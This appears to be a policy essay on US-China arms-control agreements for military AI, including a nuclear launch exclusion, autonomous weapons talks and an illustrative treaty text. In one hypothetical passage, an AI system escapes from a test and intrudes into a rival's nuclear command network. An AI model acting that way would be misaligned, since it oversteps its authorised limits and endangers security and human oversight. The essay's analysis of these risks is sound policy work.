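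Some leaders in AI are open to slowing down. Anthropic supports what it calls "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", partly because it cannot yet reliably predict how its models will behave. A company can't commit its government to an agreement, but Anthropic's position suggests that the politics could change, especially after an accident that did real damage. The draft agreement would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, and a launch exclusion could be included at that stage.

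The two camps disagree most about whether a modest agreement would help or hinder a larger one. Suppose a launch exclusion would remove 5 percent of the danger from AI and has a 60 percent chance of success, for an expected reduction of 3 percent. A capability limit would remove 80 percent of the danger but has only a 3 percent chance, for an expected reduction of 2.4 percent. Governments should then pursue both, even if pursuing the exclusion halved the chance of a capability limit, because the expected reduction would still be 4.2 percent. If the capability limit had a 10 percent chance on its own, and the exclusion still halved it, governments should pursue only the limit, for an expected reduction of 8 percent rather than 7.

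The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 offers evidence for both sides. It moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, which ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public and, with it, much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing, and a comprehensive treaty was not ready until 1996. But talks on a complete ban had already stalled over inspections in 1963, and without the partial treaty the superpowers might have kept testing in the atmosphere.

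## Which other uses could be ruled out, and what terms would help a deal last?

If a launch exclusion worked, governments might look for other uses of AI to rule out. Four candidates are AI-run cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, AI help with biological weapons, autonomous weapons that attack people, and uncrewed forces in a contested strait or border area.

Older treaties suggest that an exclusion is more likely to last if both rivals fear the use, if they can state clearly what the rule forbids, if they give up little by abstaining, and if others would notice a violation. The table shows judgments of how well the four candidates meet these four tests, with the launch exclusion for comparison.

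| Exclusion | Shared fear | Clear boundary | Low cost of abstaining | Visible breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ordering a nuclear launch | Strong | Fairly clear | Yes | Poor |
| AI-run cyberattacks on nuclear command | Strong | Target fairly clear, "AI-run" less so | Mostly | The damage may show, but not who approved it |
| AI help with biological weapons | Strong | Poor, because of overlap with medicine | Yes, for states that obey the existing ban | Very poor |
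| Autonomous weapons that attack people | Uneven | Disputed | No | Poor |
| Uncrewed forces in a strait or border area | Moderate | Clear on a map | No | Good in the air and on the surface, poor underwater |

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

In September 2026, two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare,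 a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Both countries have good reason to fear such an attack. A government whose warning network failed during a crisis might have minutes to decide whether its rival was about to strike. Both would also give up fairly little by abstaining, because a person could still order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. That makes the rule easier to accept but leaves both countries exposed to deliberate attacks. Adding power grids and banks to the list would require them to give up more, since armed forces may want to attack those targets in a war, and would make the boundary harder to draw.

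A victim might find the malicious software without learning whether a person had approved its use. Sisson's rule could also discourage honesty about accidents. If an American AI system escaped from a test and entered a Chinese command network, the American government would want to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but saying so would admit a violation of the rule. An agreement would therefore need to treat an accident leniently if the responsible government reported it quickly.

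A hotline helps only if someone answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, as Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out in AsiaOne. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. The same reluctance would also limit the AI incident channel that the two governments announced later in September.

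Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals. China's foreign ministry at least covers AI in its arms control department, while responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons by any method, so a state that used AI to design one would break it. Finke counts 189 parties and notes that none has withdrawn. But President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated the treaty, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States. The Soviet program stayed largely hidden for years even though it employed tens of thousands of people, and design work on a computer would be easier to hide.

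The boundary between beneficial and harmful uses is also unclear, because a model that predicts how a mutation will change a virus can help a laboratory make either a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

Biological weapons are a poor candidate for an agreement that leaves AI capability alone. The attackers that governments all fear most are probably terrorists or people acting alone, and a promise about what states do with AI wouldn't restrain them. States could instead require AI developers to block dangerous requests, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Blocking requests works as a use limit while the developer runs the model. Once anyone can download the model, users can remove the block, and the surest protection is a model that lacks the dangerous ability, which is a capability limit.

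### Weapons that choose whom to attack

According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the United Nations want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their operators can't predict and autonomous weapons that deliberately target people. A ban on targeting people has the clearer boundary, though a weapon that attacks only vehicles will also kill the people inside.

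Armed forces have some reasons of their own to worry about these weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that they could escalate conflicts unexpectedly and be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. But giving them up could put a military at a disadvantage, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, while a drone that picks its own target can keep working without one. Compliance could also be hard to verify, since outsiders who examine a drone's wreckage may not be able to tell whether a person approved the attack.

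States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers before armies had widely used them. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and spreading fast, so a ban on them would come at a later stage than the laser ban did.

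On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible agreement, including a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and accountability measures. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automated transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

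In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed AI weapons negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Later that month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Members instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called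 the outcome a significant achievement but also a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The American position in Geneva fits Bessent's narrowest description of the Shenzhen understanding, in which a person has to approve only the start of a major operation.

The three largest military powers also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is:

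- **United States:** The Pentagon's 2023 directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including one that an operator can still stop. It allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- **China:** A 2022 Chinese paper describes the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features. They are lethal, they act with no human control during the entire task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.
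- **Russia:** Russian papers define them as uncrewed systems, other than munitions, that carry out combat or support missions with no involvement by an operator.

A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it back is autonomous under the American definition, but it falls outside China's unacceptable category and probably isn't autonomous under Russia's definition. China can support a ban in principle while giving up very little, since few armies would want a weapon with all five features of its unacceptable category. In 2023 it said it would back a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once states agreed on definitions and conditions were right, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Russia told the September meeting that each state should choose its own form of human control, which would leave almost nothing for a treaty to require.

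Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to their rivalry. Even with a better definition, an exclusion is unlikely to last if the strongest states expect to lose battles because of it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard it can be to set a limit of this kind even within one country. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for all lawful purposes.

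Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The company accepted partly autonomous weapons and did not rule out fully autonomous ones in the future. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, and said it had no interest in either use.

In February the Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Creutz recounts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

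OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement kept similar limits, but the published wording on autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy required human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so this wording restrains the Pentagon less than Anthropic's would have.

This complicates the argument that governments will readily accept limits on things they don't want to do. The Pentagon said it didn't want fully autonomous weapons of this kind and still refused to let a contract forbid them. A government may value the freedom to change its mind, or object to who is setting the limit. The second reason would matter less in a deal with China, because the American government would set the limit itself and get the same promise in return. Congress has already legislated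 on human action in nuclear decisions, which suggests resistance is weaker there than for battlefield weapons.

### Uncrewed forces and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

An agreement could keep uncrewed ships and aircraft out of part of the Taiwan Strait or away from a disputed border. Negotiators could draw the boundary on a map. Radar could detect most violations above the water, but underwater craft would be much harder to find.

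The United States would probably lose too much from a ban on drones in the Taiwan Strait, which is only about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, described a plan to fill the strait with drones to slow a Chinese invasion. A ban would rule out that plan. Taiwan also relies on drones, and it would not take part in a US-China negotiation.

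Uncrewed forces also may not make a crisis more dangerous. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The greater worry is speed, since Chinese and American scholars have both suggested that AI could make combat too fast for people to control (CNAS 2021).

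Rules about how uncrewed forces behave look more realistic than a ban on their presence. The best model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. In 1967, for example, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

The agreement did not bar either side from any waters, but it required ships to avoid collisions, stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions when maneuvering close together. They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other. Each side also had to warn mariners three to five days before any activity at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

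The annual reviews of incidents usually drew little publicity. Naval officers discussed ships and signals, which they all knew well, and each side could expect to need the other's cooperation the following year. The agreement had no inspectors or court. It renewed automatically every three years, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

The limits of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement were clear in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Rules for avoiding accidents could not settle the two governments' disagreement about whether the Americans had a right to sail through those waters.

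The United States and China have similar arrangements, but theirs have been less steady. The two militaries agreed on regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and on rules for encounters at sea in 2014. China canceled the talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A review meeting can't prevent misunderstandings if one side cancels it whenever relations get worse.

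Adapting the 1972 rules to AI would also take more precise drafting. The Soviet Union had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the final text left safe distances largely to the captains' judgment. An autonomous boat needs a number or another rule that programmers can write down. Negotiators would need to agree on a signal that shows a crewed ship whether a person is controlling an approaching vessel, and on a procedure for returning lost craft. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and took five days to return it.

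### Why a durable deal can be harder to negotiate

Annual meetings and automatic renewal make a deal easier to enforce, because each side has more future cooperation to lose by cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that they can also make the deal harder to reach. States first have to agree on one of several deals they would all prefer to no deal, and then enforce it. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

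Suppose a state gets 1 point a year without an agreement, 2 under a version that favors its rival and 4 under a version that favors itself. Cheating would bring it 1 extra point for a year and then end the agreement for good. The state will keep the less favorable version only if next year matters at least half as much to it as this year.

Suppose the state could refuse that version for a year, hoping its rival gives in. If next year matters 60 percent as much as this year, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 33 percent. If next year matters 90 percent as much, a 6 percent chance is enough. A more patient state is therefore less likely to cheat but more likely to delay the agreement. If both states hold out, they may go years without an agreement.

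The wording of a launch exclusion could cause this kind of delay. The United States might insist on a narrow rule that leaves its warning software alone, while China might hold out for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A short initial term would reduce what either side loses by accepting the other's wording. But a state may see less reason to comply as the term nears its end, unless it expects a renewal.

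### How long should an agreement last?

Finke examines how treaties end and applies the lessons to an AI agreement that caps the computing power used in training. None of the treaties in the survey set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt instead with members that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year term for a compute cap. During that time, a new organization would propose the conditions for loosening the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the deal for two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data center has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

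A launch exclusion needs different terms from a compute cap. A cap holds back development that might become very valuable and safe, so members need a way to relax it. A launch exclusion doesn't need to expire when the technology improves, because better AI would not by itself make it safe or useful for a machine to order a nuclear launch. The notice period should depend on how long the other side would need to protect its forces against a rival that was about to automate launch orders.

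A withdrawal clause can also lead to disputes over whether a state has left. North Korea announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before it took effect and announced it again in 2003. Many members still don't recognize the withdrawal. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter. It requires 12 months' notice, and a member fighting a war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, but its wartime rule would still suit a launch exclusion because states would be most tempted to leave in a crisis, as Egypt's dismissal of UN peacekeepers in 1967 showed.

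### An illustrative launch agreement

A short agreement between the United States and China might contain these clauses:

- **Scope:** Only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. No automated system may originate or approve an order to use them, transfer the authority to launch, or launch a weapon unless at least two people act. No attack warning may reach a leader until an officer has examined data from two independent sensors. The agreement does not restrict research or any other use of AI.
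- **Definition:** An automated system is any equipment or software that carries out one of these steps without a person acting at that step, whatever technology it uses.
- **Notification:** The parties exchange their written procedures for these steps, without locations or timings. Each gives 90 days' notice before changing the role of people or automated systems in them. Each reports within 24 hours any false alarm that raised the readiness of its nuclear forces.
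- **Review:** Officers responsible for nuclear operations meet every year, and within 14 days if either party asks. They record any change to the agreement in writing, with an end date if it is temporary.
- **Response to breach:** A party that suspects a violation may ask for an explanation and for records of the event. If it is still not satisfied after 60 days, it may suspend its own obligations. An accident does not count as a violation if the responsible party reports it on time and corrects the cause.
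- **Duration:** The agreement lasts five years and renews automatically. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, but not during an armed conflict between the two.
- **Other nuclear states:** Any other nuclear-armed state may join on the same terms. Either party may raise an outsider's conduct at a review, but that conduct does not suspend the agreement.

The scope clause allows AI to help with warning but requires an officer to check the evidence. It does not mention chips, so a dispute over export controls would not give either party a legal reason to stop complying. The definition covers old electronics as well as AI. The rule on written changes follows the Sinai treaty's procedure for agreed changes, and the end dates are meant to prevent the confusion that private, open-ended permissions caused in Sinai.

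Both militaries would probably object most to reporting false alarms, because the reports would reveal weaknesses in their warning systems. If their objections threatened the deal, negotiators could require reports only of alarms that the other side might have noticed, such as those that caused missiles or bombers to move.

The ban on transferring launch authority would make it hard for Russia to join while it keeps the Perimeter system. Smaller nuclear states might have their own reasons to stay out. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries and argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. India and Pakistan would also each be reluctant to join without the other. The United States and China could start without these countries, because neither would gain much by automating its launches in response to a third state doing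 so.

### A false alarm and a software upgrade

Suppose the agreement is in force during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese missile trucks leave their bases minutes after an American rocket carries a satellite into orbit. They return that night. American analysts suspect that software misclassified the rocket as an attack and sent the trucks out.

Even if they are right, ordering trucks to move is not ordering a launch, so the software's order alone would not be a violation. China's compliance depends on whether an officer checked two sensors before the warning reached a Chinese leader. Washington gets no answer on the incident channel for two days, then asks for the records. They show that a radar had failed and that the officer had passed on the warning after seeing only satellite data.

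If China had reported the false alarm within 24 hours and then changed the procedure, the episode would have counted as an accident under the agreement. Because it did not, the United States could treat the episode as a violation, but it would have to wait 60 days before suspending its own obligations, and by then the crisis might be over. If China refused to hand over the records, the United States would have to decide whether an agreement it could not fully check was still better than none. The procedure would not help during the hours when the trucks were moving and American leaders did not know why.

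Two years later, the United States plans to install AI that reroutes launch orders around damaged parts of its network and resends any that go missing. The system doesn't decide to use nuclear weapons, and the agreement allows machines to transmit orders. But if the system resends an order that the president has canceled, it would in effect be issuing a new one.

The United States gives 90 days' notice and describes what the system does but not the routes it uses. China asks for a meeting, and the officers agree that every order must carry an expiry time and that the system must confirm with a person before resending one. If the officers could not agree, the United States could install the system anyway, and China could start the procedure for a suspected breach. Requiring two people to launch each weapon would still provide some protection, although they might not know that the order was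 out of date. If the United States had installed the system without giving notice, China would probably have found out only through a spy or a leak.
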